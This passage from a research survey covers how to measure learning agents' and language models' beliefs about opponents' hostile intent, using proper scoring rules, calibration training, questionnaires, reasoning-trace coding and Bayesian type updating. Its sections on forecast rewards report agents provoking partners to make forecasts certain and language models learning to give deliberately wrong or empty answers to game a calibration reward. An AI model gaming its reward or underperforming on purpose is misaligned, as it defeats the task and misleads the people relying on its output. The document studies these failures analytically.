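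An experimenter who has programmed the opponents can record an agent's beliefs about their type by training its belief output to predict type. Before each match, the computer draws an aggressor or a security-seeker without telling the agent which. After each round, the belief output gives a probability that the opponent is an aggressor, and training reduces the squared difference between this probability and the hidden label, which is 1 for an aggressor and 0 for a security-seeker. In the first section's example, the output with the lowest average error after a first-round attack is 0.63, the Bayesian benchmark, so training can move the network toward the benchmark without anyone programming Bayes' rule into it.

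### When the score becomes part of the reward

Adding the forecast score to the agent's reward gives the agent an incentive to make its opponent easier to predict, as Pęski and Stewart found in repeated games.

In one example, a prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the partner defects at random in half of all rounds until the agent first defects, then always defects. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages 1.5. Its best forecast is a 0.5 probability of defection, which earns 0.75 under the quadratic rule. An agent that provokes the partner ends up in permanent mutual defection, where it earns only 1 a round from the game but can forecast defection with certainty and earn the full 1 for its forecast. In a long match, the one-off gain from the first defection adds little to the agent's average payoff.

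If the experimenter multiplies the forecast score by a weight *w*, steady cooperation earns 1.5 + 0.75*w* a round and provocation earns 1 + *w*. The two are equal when *w* is 2.

| Weight on the forecast score | Reward per round from cooperating | Reward per round after provoking the partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 4.00 |

When the reward for accurate forecasts has a weight of 3, the agent does best by provoking the other player into defecting predictably. Its forecasts of defection are correct both before the provocation (0.5) and after it (1), so checking their accuracy would not reveal a problem. A researcher who saw the agent constantly defect while forecasting defection with near certainty might conclude that suspicion had made it aggressive, when the forecast reward had caused both.

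Scoring beliefs about an opponent's type removes part of this problem, because the computer draws the type before the match and the agent's moves cannot change it. But if attacking an opponent exposes its type, the agent may attack just to learn the type and raise its score. When 30 per cent of opponents are aggressors, an agent that knows only this rate and reports 0.3 scores 0.79 on average, while an agent that knows each opponent's type scores 1.

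The theory of scoring rules usually assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast "can influence the predicted event", as McCarthy put it in 1956 (quoted in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, 2025). An agent that forecasts the moves of an opponent it is playing against violates this assumption in almost every game with more than one round.

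The forecast can also influence the event. If the part of the network that chooses actions takes the belief output as an input, a forecast of attack may lead the agent to attack, and the opponent's retaliation then confirms the forecast. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, analysed predictions that affect their own outcomes, such as public predictions about the stock market. They found that the report with the highest expected score generally differs from what the forecaster believes after making it. When there are two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, a suitable scoring rule can bring that report as close as desired to an accurate one, but no rule can guarantee this with more than two outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also showed that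 proper rules can reward experts for manipulating events through their predictions, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in his model.

### Keeping the forecasts from changing the play

A separate loss removes the incentive to provoke, because the agent gets no reward for acting in ways that improve its forecast. The loss can still change how the agent plays, because it trains layers that the agent uses both to forecast and to choose actions. *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (2023) deliberately uses shared layers to alter the agent's strategies against different opponents. For an experimenter who wants to know what an existing kind of agent believes, this effect means that the measurement changes the agent.

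One remedy is to let forecast errors adjust only the belief output's own weights. If the choice of action does not use the output, the agent then learns to play exactly as it would have without it. However, the output can use only features that the agent learned for other purposes. A poor forecast may mean that the agent kept no information about its opponent, or that it kept the information in a form too complex for the output to use. Even if a good forecast shows that the information is present, the agent may not use it to choose its actions.

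Another remedy is to stop training, copy the agent and fix the copy's rule for choosing actions. The experimenter then trains a belief output on the copy's matches. Because the rule is fixed, scoring the forecasts cannot train the copy to provoke anyone. Giving the output its own adjustable version of the earlier layers should improve the forecasts, but they may then reflect what a new network can learn from the matches rather than what the agent had learned. A frozen copy also captures only one stage of training, so the experimenter needs a new copy and a new belief output at each stage to follow an agent's suspicion as it develops.

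A simpler option is to keep the weight on the score small, as with forecast payments to people. In the example above, the weight would have to be below 2, but this threshold depends on the payoffs and on how the partner reacts. If the partner is also learning, the experimenter won't know the threshold in advance. Experimenters can check whether the belief task changes behavior by also training agents with no belief output, just as experiments with people include groups that never report beliefs.

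### Payments that exist only in the prompt

An experimenter can give a language model the same instructions as a human participant, including a promise of $8 for an accurate forecast. The model receives no money, and answering does not change its weights. The promise may still change the answer, but only through its wording, as any text in the prompt may. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that experiments on people can assume that participants prefer more money to less. They consider it hard to justify a comparable assumption about a language model, and difficult to create credible incentives in a simulation.

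An experimenter can test whether a described payment affects a model's reports by replacing it with one that rewards exaggeration, such as the flawed payment at the start of the previous section. A model that tried to maximise that payment would move its reports to 0 or 1. If the model being tested gives the same probabilities under both payments and when the prompt mentions no payment, the described incentive has no visible effect. The reports might still be accurate, as most people's were when Healy and Kagel tried the flawed payment.

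One advantage of language models over human participants is that an experimenter can ask for a belief in one conversation and a move in another, so the question about belief cannot influence the move. Both conversations start from the same description of the game. Yamin and colleagues collected beliefs and decisions this way.

### Training a language model with a proper score

A score can act as a real incentive if it is the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers have used this method to improve calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model states 70 per cent confidence in its answers, about 70 per cent of them are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups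 of answers with similar stated confidence.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. For each question, the model reasoned, answered, analysed its own uncertainty and stated a confidence *q*. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence. This comes to 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model with a reward for correctness alone.

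*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained a model's stated confidence but not its answers. The model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, first answered a trivia question. The program then held the answer fixed while the model stated its confidence from 0 to 10, and rewarded the model using a logarithmic score. The table compares the model before and after training.

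| Study | Test questions | Calibration error of the comparison model | Calibration error after training with a proper score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Same kind as in training (HotpotQA) | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Damani and colleagues | Average of six other sets | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Same kind as in training (TriviaQA) | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Medical exams (MedQA) | 0.45 | 0.11 |
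| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Accuracy on the familiar questions barely changed in either study. Damani and colleagues also found that rewarding a model for careful probabilities improved calibration much more than asking for them. The model trained on correctness alone had a calibration error of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when it was told to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The model trained with the proper score had an error of only 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. None of the models in these studies had more than nine billion parameters, so the results may differ for much larger ones.

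### Wrong answers that pay

Language models can exploit a forecast score much like the agent that provokes its partner. Damani and colleagues took a model that already answered accurately and continued its training with the squared-error score as the only reward. The model began to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero while its calibration was perfect. When the researchers used the score to train only the analysis and the stated confidence, not the answer, accuracy stayed at 62 per cent and calibration error was 0.08.

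A reward for correctness removes the incentive to give deliberately wrong answers only if it is large enough relative to the penalty for squared error. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the squared error of the reported confidence is multiplied by *k* and subtracted. If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p* as its confidence, its expected score is *p* − *kp*(1 − *p*). With *k* = 1 this equals *p*², so a better chance of being right always raises the expected score. With *k* = 2 it equals *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is between 0 and one-half. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right then loses 0.12 points on average by giving its best answer, whereas it would score 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

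Tan, Lin and colleagues tested this in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), using a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and a similar set of questions with missing paragraphs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training with each of four rewards.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
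| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness and squared error, weight 1 | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness and squared error, weight 2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score, weight 1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |

With a weight of 2, accuracy fell by more than half on the hard questions and by about a sixth on the easy ones, as the calculation suggests, because failing deliberately raises the expected reward only when the model is likely to be wrong. The logarithmic score reduced accuracy more because it makes deliberate failure the better choice whenever the chance of success is below about 65 per cent.

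It is harder to predict whether a model will learn the strategy in training. With the same weight of 2, accuracy hardly changed on one set of mathematics problems and fell almost to zero on another. Damani and colleagues saw a complete collapse under the logarithmic score in a simple guessing task, but on HotpotQA their model still answered 59.5 per cent of questions correctly. Their HotpotQA test questions included all the necessary paragraphs, so the test may have missed a collapse confined to hard questions. These experiments had no opponent to provoke, but they show that training can lead a model to give up reward on its main task to make the event it forecasts certain, as an agent does when it provokes its opponent in the game.

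Even among scoring rules that give no such incentive, the choice of rule can affect what a model learns to report. The same report scores best on average under every strictly proper rule, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalise reports that are too high or too low, and training rarely reaches the best report exactly. Tan and colleagues found that models trained under rules that penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence tended to state lower confidence. An experimenter who used such a rule for forecasts of attack might therefore record less suspicion than with another rule.

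### From factual questions to judgments of intent

Damani and colleagues and Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested whether calibration carries over to new questions, but these were also quiz questions, on subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics, science and medicine, and none were about another agent's intentions. Training on trivia greatly improved calibration on medical questions but did not reduce the error on common-sense ones. Damani and colleagues found an average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions, which is about as large as the 0.22 by which the agent in the first section's example over-attributed hostility.

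The tasks also require different judgments. In a quiz, the model judges whether its own answer is right, and it may learn to lower its confidence when a paragraph is missing or a name is unfamiliar. To judge intent, it has to compare how likely a hostile opponent and a frightened one would be to act as this one did. A model could be good at noticing gaps in its own knowledge and still be too quick to infer hostility from a single attack.

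Calibration also depends on how common each type of opponent is. Suppose a model learns from games in which 59 per cent of opponents are aggressors, and the experimenter then tests it where only 30 per cent are. Its report of 0.85 after one attack was well calibrated in training but is now 0.22 too high. Unless the model can learn that the population has changed, this error reflects its training rather than a tendency to misread attacks.

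A model can be well calibrated even if it ignores the evidence. One that gives every opponent a 0.30 probability of being an aggressor is perfectly calibrated when 30 per cent of them are. Its average quadratic score is 0.79, compared with 0.86 for a model that updates correctly after one round. Experimenters therefore need to check whether reports distinguish aggressors from security-seekers, as well as whether they match the overall frequencies. Bani-Harouni and colleagues made a similar check on their quizzes. On the common-sense questions, their training improved the separation of right from wrong answers but did not improve calibration error.

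### Scoring beliefs about motives

Training a model directly on judgments of intent would avoid the transfer problem, but it requires a correct answer for every case. Game records don't include the true motives of a human opponent or another language model.

Human judges could supply the missing answers, but the score would then reward agreement with the judges. If they tended to see hostility in ambiguous moves, a model with a more accurate belief would score lower by reporting it than by imitating them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyse the general problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, a system answers questions about the weather, but its developers have measurements only of temperature, rain and wind, so their feedback on its answers about sunshine cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone. The system may learn to give whatever answer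 the developers would judge correct, even when it believes something else. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honest reports, even if all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem does not establish how often such training would succeed.

Asking for a written explanation instead of a probability does not solve this problem. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) develops proper scores for students' written reviews of each other's homework. A language model extracts specific points from the instructors' reviews, such as whether one step of a proof is correct, and identifies whether the student agrees, disagrees or does not comment. The same method could divide an explanation of an attack into claims about greed, fear and error. But the homework score uses the instructor's review as the truth, and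 there is no equivalent for an attack by a human player.

The experimenter can fix the opponent's type and score the agent's beliefs about motive against that hidden label. This can reward accurate beliefs even when greedy and frightened opponents attack equally often, where scoring forecasts of their actions could not. In the first section's example of such opponents, an agent that becomes certain of greed will score worse on average than one that keeps assigning equal probability to greed and fear.

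An opponent's label, "greedy" or "frightened", has to correspond to something in its program. Calling an always-defect program greedy does not give it a motive. The label means more if the opponent calculates its best response, using prisoner's-dilemma payoffs for the greedy type and stag-hunt payoffs for the frightened type. The experimenter can then also ask the agent what the opponent would do if it were safe from attack, as in the first section, and score the answer. If the opponent is a language model told to play a greedy state, the label describes only the instruction, which the model may not follow. Before using such labels to score beliefs, the experimenter should check that the model still attacks when it has nothing to fear and stops when an attack would gain it nothing.

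## Asking language models what another agent intends

A researcher can ask a language model about an opponent's motive even when nobody can check the answer. The form of the question limits what the answer can measure. A rating records how well a named motive fits, according to the model, a probability allows comparison with the Bayesian benchmark, and an open explanation may mention motives the researcher had not considered. Many models write out their reasoning before they choose a move, and a researcher can look for beliefs in that text without asking a question.

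### Rating a named motive

In a rating question, the model rates how strongly it agrees that the other agent had a particular motive. After an attack, the question could be: "The other player wanted to gain at my expense. Answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree)."

*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) used twelve statements of this kind about a doctor who learns of a colleague's fraudulent billing, three for each of four motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and the wish to harm. The models attributed less malice than people did to a doctor who reported the fraud. None of the statements quite describes attributed hostility, because a person can seek an advantage that leaves nobody worse off, or want to harm someone without gaining from it. The belief that another agent wants to gain at one's expense therefore needs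 a separate statement.

Ratings let a model attribute several motives at once, such as greed and fear. But Bayes' rule doesn't determine whether an agent that should assign a motive a probability of 0.63 ought to answer 3 or 4 on a six-point scale, so ratings are more useful for comparing the same model across situations, or models with people.

Someone who tends to find any explanation likely will also score high for hostility on a rating scale. *Hostile Attribution Bias Mediates the Relationship Between Structural Variations* describes one such scale for people. It has eight scenes with two hostile explanations each, and respondents rate every explanation from 0 (not at all likely) to 3 (very likely). The children in *Attributional and attentional bias in children with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits* instead chose between two hostile and two benign explanations, which appeared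 in random order. Random order is sensible with language models too, since a model may choose an option because of its position or letter.

### Giving a probability to each type of opponent

A question about the opponent's type might read: "How likely is it that your opponent is an aggressor, and how likely that it is a security-seeker? The two numbers must add up to 100." If the experimenter programmed the opponents, the answer can be checked against an exact benchmark.

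*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) used a multiple-choice version. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model played 250 games of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each lasting thirty rounds, and saw a record of the last ten rounds. Its opponent always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played tit-for-tat or grim. The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked which of the five strategies the opponent was using. They read the probability that the model gave to each option letter as its next piece of text, and rescaled the five probabilities to add up to 1. The table gives the percentage of correct identifications.

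| Opponent's strategy | Before any reasoning | After all the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 91 | 96 |
| Always cooperate | 2 | 88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49 | 51 |
| Random | 0 | 26 |
| Grim | 10 | 21 |

Accuracy against hostile opponents means little without accuracy against peaceful ones, because a model that answered "always defect" in every round would score 100 per cent in the first row. Before it reasoned, the model scored 91 per cent in that row but recognised an opponent that always cooperated only 2 per cent of the time, so the 91 per cent is weak evidence that it could detect hostility.

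The model's mistakes against tit-for-tat are the most relevant to attributed hostility. The average probability it assigned to the right answer fell from 0.56 in the first ten rounds to 0.43 in the last ten. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly misclassified an opponent that was copying its defections as one that would defect regardless of what the model did.

Some of this was not error, because tit-for-tat, grim and always-defect would all have left the same record after ten visible rounds of mutual defection. If the three were equally likely at the start, each should get a probability of about one-third. A model that gives always-defect 0.9 therefore overestimates it by about 0.57. Dividing the probability equally would be correct, but an accuracy score would often count that model's answer as wrong. Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge that the short record can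 make several opponents indistinguishable. Measuring each model's distance from the Bayesian benchmark would have separated justified uncertainty from premature suspicion.

The probability of an option letter also differs from a probability that the model writes down. If the letter for always-defect has a probability of 0.9, the model would choose it in about nine answers out of ten, but the same model might write that it is 60 per cent sure. Researchers need to specify which number they mean by the model's belief. The letters in this experiment stood for strategies, not motives.

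### Explanations and the hostility questionnaire

An open question, such as "Why did the other player attack you?", does not suggest a motive, so any hostile motive in the answer comes from the model. The researcher then needs rules for turning the answer into a score.

The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire measures how people attribute hostility to others. In one scene, respondents imagine walking past a group of teenagers and hearing them laugh. They write why they think it happened and what they would do about it. They also rate how deliberate the act was, how angry it would make them and how much they would blame the other person or group.

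Trained raters score each written explanation from 1 to 5. An accident scores 1, an act that was deliberate to some degree but not meant to harm scores about 3, and a deliberate attempt to harm scores 5. The planned reaction has a separate scale, where 1 is doing nothing, 3 is telling the person not to do it again, and 5 is physical retaliation.

The hostility scale does not match attributed hostility exactly. A driver who cuts in front of another to save time gains at the other's expense without wishing harm. An explanation that describes this motive scores about 3. A researcher studying games would need an extra code for attempts to gain at another's expense.

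The accidental scenes are useful because the other person's intent is not in doubt. Lyu and colleagues used answers from people with traumatic brain injuries and from healthy people. In the half of the sample that they kept for testing, human raters gave the two groups these average scores:

| Scenes | Brain-injury group | Healthy group |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Ambiguous | 1.97 | 1.69 |
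| Intentional | 2.42 | 2.35 |

The groups differed significantly in the accidental and ambiguous scenes but not in the intentional ones. Different experiences with other people could explain higher scores for ambiguous scenes more easily than higher scores for accidents. Conversely, a respondent who finds no hostility in the intentional scenes may be too trusting.

Scoring the explanations takes raters many hours. Lyu and colleagues tried to automate it with two language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and Google's Flan-T5-Large. They trained both on scored answers from 84 people and tested them on answers from another 86. The correlation between two human raters' hostility scores was just under 0.88. After training, GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores correlated with the average human score at 0.93 and Flan-T5's at 0.87, up from 0.84 and 0.48. The trained models' correlations were about 0.10 lower on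 answers from a separate group of students, perhaps because different raters had scored those answers.

In this study the models scored attributions that people had made. If someone writes that the teenagers were mocking him, a score of 5 means his explanation is hostile. The score doesn't measure how the model would have explained the laughter. To measure the model's own attribution, a researcher would have to give it the scene and ask why the teenagers laughed.

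No published study appears to have given the full questionnaire to a language model in this way. Its scenes, or discussions of them, may have appeared in the models' training text. *Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication* (2026) raises this concern about short-story tests of whether models understand other minds, since a model could do well by recognizing a story instead of reasoning about it. New scenes with the same mix of accidental, ambiguous and deliberate acts would reduce this risk.

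*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests how models judge responsibility and blame, using stories with bad outcomes in Chinese and English. Its 320 general scenes per language avoid literal labels that would give away the answer. But people can blame a careless driver without thinking him hostile, so a judgment of blame can't substitute for a judgment of motive.

Wu and Shi tested open explanations with a story about Stephan, an insurance employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers. They had Gemma 4, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, complete a sentence that began "Stephan acted this way because he wanted to". This opening presupposes a goal, so it leaves little room for explanations such as fear or accident. In a question about an attack, the same opening would push the model toward explanations such as greed or malice.

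The completions were also sensitive to irrelevant detail. When Stephan reported the problem within his company, 35 per cent of completions mentioned duty, but this rose to 72 per cent when the researchers added a sentence about an armchair he had moved in his apartment. When he reported it to the authorities, adding the same sentence reduced mentions of duty from 35 to 9 per cent. Malice remained rare, appearing in no more than 7 per cent of completions in any version with the armchair. Testing one wording may therefore be enough to find that a model seldom mentions malice unprompted in this story, but not to measure how often it mentions duty.

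The results also depend on who codes the answers. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, classified the answers without being told which came from people. Its percentages for the human answers correlated at 0.91 with those of the researchers who had collected them, but it found duty in 45 to 74 per cent of the answers about an employee who reported the problem, while the original coding had found it in 33 to 46 per cent. Wu and Shi dealt with this difference by having the same model code both the human and machine answers.

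### Coding the reasoning before a move

A model's private reasoning is the text it writes before its final answer. The researcher gives this text to a coder and asks, "Does this passage explain the opponent's last defection as greed, fear, punishment, error or habit?" Asking the coder instead of the model avoids prompting the model to think about motives it would not otherwise have considered.

Such reasoning often contains several explanations. In one game against tit-for-tat, the model that Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied first raised the possibility that its opponent was copying its moves, then wrote that the opponent was trying to punish and exploit it. Punishing would be a response to what the model did, while exploiting would be an attempt to gain at its expense, so a count of suspicious words would combine two different motives.

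Counting words would also fail to distinguish ideas the model rejected from its conclusions. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds in which the model misidentified a tit-for-tat opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning. The coder therefore needs to record each explanation and whether the model kept it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested which sentences mattered by deleting them one at a time and measuring how much each deletion changed the model's predictions of the later text. If deleting a sentence about exploitation doesn't change those predictions, the sentence is weak evidence that suspicion influenced the decision.

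A model can reason cautiously without suspecting the other player. *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, an evaluation of 22 models, distinguishes reasoning based on beliefs about the other player from maximin reasoning, which picks the action with the best worst-case result. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the worst result is 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so a maximin player defects without estimating how likely the other player is to defect. A coder who marked every mention of the worst case as suspicion would record hostility that the model never attributed to the other player.

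Reasoning text can also omit ideas that the model was processing. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. In 74 per cent of all rounds, terms for exploitation appeared in the tool's output but not in the written reasoning.

### How the format changes the answer

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. Suppose a model rating an opponent's malice gives 0.6 to the digit 1, 0.3 to 2 and 0.1 to 5. Taking the most likely digit gives a rating of 1, while weighting the digits by probability gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.7. Randomly sampled answers also average 1.7 at a temperature of 1, the setting that leaves the probabilities unchanged. At a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely digits, they average about 1.55. A researcher who records only one of these figures loses the 10% chance of a 5, a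 strong accusation of malice, so it is worth keeping the whole distribution.

The model may also give every digit a low probability. Wu and Shi discarded ratings when the digits 1 to 6 had a combined probability below 0.2. In one version of their scenario, all 600 prompts failed this test. Rescaling the digits' tiny probabilities would have produced ratings that the model was unlikely to give.

Researchers must also choose whether to put one statement or many in each prompt. When a model answers a list, its earlier answers can influence the later ones. Separate prompts prevent this, but the model then can't compare malice with self-interest before rating either. Wu and Shi used separate prompts, while earlier work by Wu had put twelve statements about motive and sixteen about character in one prompt, in random order. The two formats gave broadly similar results, but they were used with different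 models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of format.

The order of questions matters for a similar reason. A model may choose an attack because it has just called its opponent an aggressor, or call its opponent an aggressor to justify an attack it has just made. Tirapongprasert and colleagues asked about the opponent and the move separately, so neither answer could affect the other, but both questions followed the same reasoning, which the model had written while deciding how to play. *EpiAgent* (2026) prompts a model playing a simplified form of poker to choose its actions based on its beliefs about the opponent, so if belief and action agree, the model may simply be following instructions.

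Asking in separate conversations, as Yamin and colleagues did, removes this influence, but the model may form a different belief in each conversation. An experimenter can estimate these effects by asking for the belief first in some games, the move first in others, and only the move in the rest.

Wu and Shi gave each simulated respondent a persona with an age, a gender and a student status, and told the model to answer as that person would. This suits a comparison with a human survey, but the answer is then the model's prediction of someone else's judgment. Measuring an agent's own suspicion requires a question without a persona. A sample of 200 personas is also not equivalent to 200 independent people. The personas changed Gemma's ratings so little that the averages from 200 personas were within 0.03 of those from 20. Adding more would make the average look more precise without making it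 more accurate.

The name given to the counterpart may also affect a model's answer. Tirapongprasert and colleagues' prompt called it "a fixed opponent", which could suggest a player that never adapts. Payne's models played national leaders facing rival leaders, a role that may evoke accounts of real crises. An experimenter can test for such effects by keeping the record of play the same and varying whether the prompt calls the counterpart a human, a state or an AI. The prompt should also state how common aggressors are and how often each type attacks, because a model might otherwise reasonably expect states and people to behave differently. Once the prompt gives these rates, the name adds no relevant information, so any change in the reported probability comes from the name itself.

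### Learning too little from a poker opponent

A well-designed question cannot help if the model does not learn from its opponent's actions. In their 2026 workshop study, *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain tested for this learning in two-player poker. They collected 1,084 beliefs about the opponent's hidden cards from Llama-3.1-70B, Meta's 2024 open model, and compared them with two Bayesian references, one that used only the cards to count which hands the opponent could still hold and one that also used the opponent's actions.

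Suppose one-third of possible hands are strong, and a player bets with 90 per cent of strong hands and 30 per cent of weak ones. Before the player bets, an opponent should put the probability of a strong hand at 0.33. After a bet, the opponent should raise it to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60, but one who learns nothing from the bet will stay at 0.33.

Llama's probability estimates were closer to the reference that ignored the opponent's actions. The difference was small, at 0.014 in Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and never exceeds 1. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.011 to 0.017, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama also gave "trash" hands, the weakest kind, a probability of 17 per cent when the reference gave 66 per cent.

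Llama's beliefs changed, but the changes had almost no relation to the evidence. Their correlation with the correct changes was about 0.06, and they were three to six times too large. They were also no larger after strong evidence than after weak evidence. Ilanyan and Jain call this "belief inertia", although the beliefs moved a good deal.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses a test that makes the size of an update easier to interpret. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the ratio of the evidence's probability under that hypothesis to its probability under the alternative, so the log-odds should rise by the natural logarithm of that ratio. In the first section's example, an attack was four times as likely from an aggressor, so the correct rise is 1.39. An agent that goes from 0.30 to 0.85 raises its log-odds by 2.58, nearly twice as much as it should. When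 the opponent is itself a language model, the experimenters find the ratio by giving it each possible card in turn and measuring how likely it is to make the same move. The same method could work for hidden instructions to be greedy or fearful, provided the opponent follows them.

If a model judged hostility as Llama judged cards, it might raise its estimate by the same amount after a clear attack as after an ambiguous one. If the probability that the other agent is an aggressor starts at 0.30, it should rise to 0.63 after an act that is four times as likely from an aggressor as from a security-seeker, but only to 0.39 after an act that is 1.5 times as likely. A model that went to 0.63 both times would overestimate the probability by 0.24 after the second act. A model that ignored how common each type is, and treated the two as equally common when only 30 per cent were aggressors, would report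 0.80 after the clear attack instead of 0.63.

The poker results do not establish that Llama makes these errors about motives. A poker player's aim is known, because every chip one player wins comes from the other. Only the hand is hidden, and overestimating an opponent's cards is not the same as overestimating its ill will. Card probabilities can also be calculated from the deck, whereas a benchmark for motives depends on how common greedy and frightened opponents are and how each type behaves. The study covers one older model in one game. A researcher could run the same comparison with opponents of known type, using one benchmark that ignores their attacks and another that takes them into account.

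## Reading an agent's model of its opponent from its internal state

Some agents store their beliefs about an opponent as explicit probabilities, which a researcher can read directly. A trained neural network usually doesn't store them this way. Any information it holds about its opponent is in its activations, the numbers that its layers compute and pass on, and the researcher needs another tool to decode it. In both cases the researcher can learn something about the agent's beliefs without asking the agent a question that might change them.

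### Agents that keep a list of types

The agents that Albrecht and colleagues study start with a list of possible opponent types and a prior probability for each. After every round, the agent recalculates the probability of each type *θ* from the history *H* of the game:

Pr(*θ* | *H*) = *P*(*θ*) *L*(*H* | *θ*) / Σ *P*(*θ*′) *L*(*H* | *θ*′)

Here *P*(*θ*) is the prior, and *L*(*H* | *θ*) is the product of the probabilities, under type *θ*, of the actions the opponent took. The sum runs over every type on the list, so the resulting posterior probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the opponent in the first section's example attacks twice and then keeps the peace. The aggressor's term is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0384 and the security-seeker's is 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0224, so the probability of an aggressor is 0.0384/0.0608 = 0.63. The agent stores these probabilities in its memory and uses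 them to plan its moves.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the agent's forecasts of future play eventually become arbitrarily accurate if the opponent's type is fixed and the agent's list of possible types includes it and gives every type a nonzero prior. The agent may still never learn which type it faces. In one of their examples, two types cooperate for as long as the agent does. Once the agent defects, one type switches to permanent defection with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. An agent that always cooperates forecasts both perfectly but learns nothing about how readily its opponent would retaliate. If it defects once and the opponent switches, the probability that the opponent is the type more likely to switch rises from 0.5 to 0.83 and stays there, because both types now behave identically.

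The formula fails if the opponent's type changes during the game. Suppose one type always attacks, the other never does, and the computer redraws the type each round. The history soon contains both an attack and a peaceful round, which neither type could have produced alone, so both products are zero and the posterior is undefined. Albrecht and colleagues also consider adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them. This handles changing types but can give poor results when two types sometimes act alike. If the opponent always attacks and the only alternative type attacks half the time, each attack adds 1 to the constant attacker's total and 0.5 to the other's. The agent's belief in the constant attacker stays at two-thirds however long the game lasts, whereas multiplying would give odds of 1,024 to 1 after ten attacks. A researcher might mistake that two-thirds for caution, when it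 results from the update rule.

The guarantee also fails if the true type is missing from the list. For example, a frightened opponent might attack in 60 per cent of rounds, while the agent's list contains only the aggressor (80 per cent) and the security-seeker (20 per cent). After 12 attacks and 8 peaceful rounds, the agent's probability that the opponent is an aggressor rises from 0.30 to 0.99. The posterior compares the listed types only with one another, so it can approach certainty when none of them is right. The error is visible in the agent's forecasts, because it now expects attacks in 79 per cent of rounds but has seen them in 60 per cent. Albrecht and colleagues developed a statistical test that an agent can run during play to check whether its listed types are correct.

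Wrong types can also make an agent fail repeatedly. In another example from Albrecht and colleagues, an agent must choose the same action as its opponent. The opponent alternates between left and right, starting with left, but the only type on the agent's list starts with right. The agent chooses the wrong action every time and always expects the next one to succeed. Albrecht and colleagues suggest adding a model to the list that learns the opponent's behaviour from scratch.

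A researcher who reads an agent's posterior only at the end of a game can miss an early suspicion that affected the outcome. Albrecht and colleagues compared ten methods of setting the priors in 78 simple two-player games, varying the kinds of types and opponents and how far ahead the agent planned. The agent's list always held ten types, including the true one. The agent often identified its opponent within three to five rounds, and in most cases within twenty. The priors still affected its long-run payoffs, because they influenced its opening moves and the other player adapted to those. An agent could therefore give up an unfounded suspicion by the fifth round and remain in a conflict that its first moves began.

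### A belief about whether the other is an enemy

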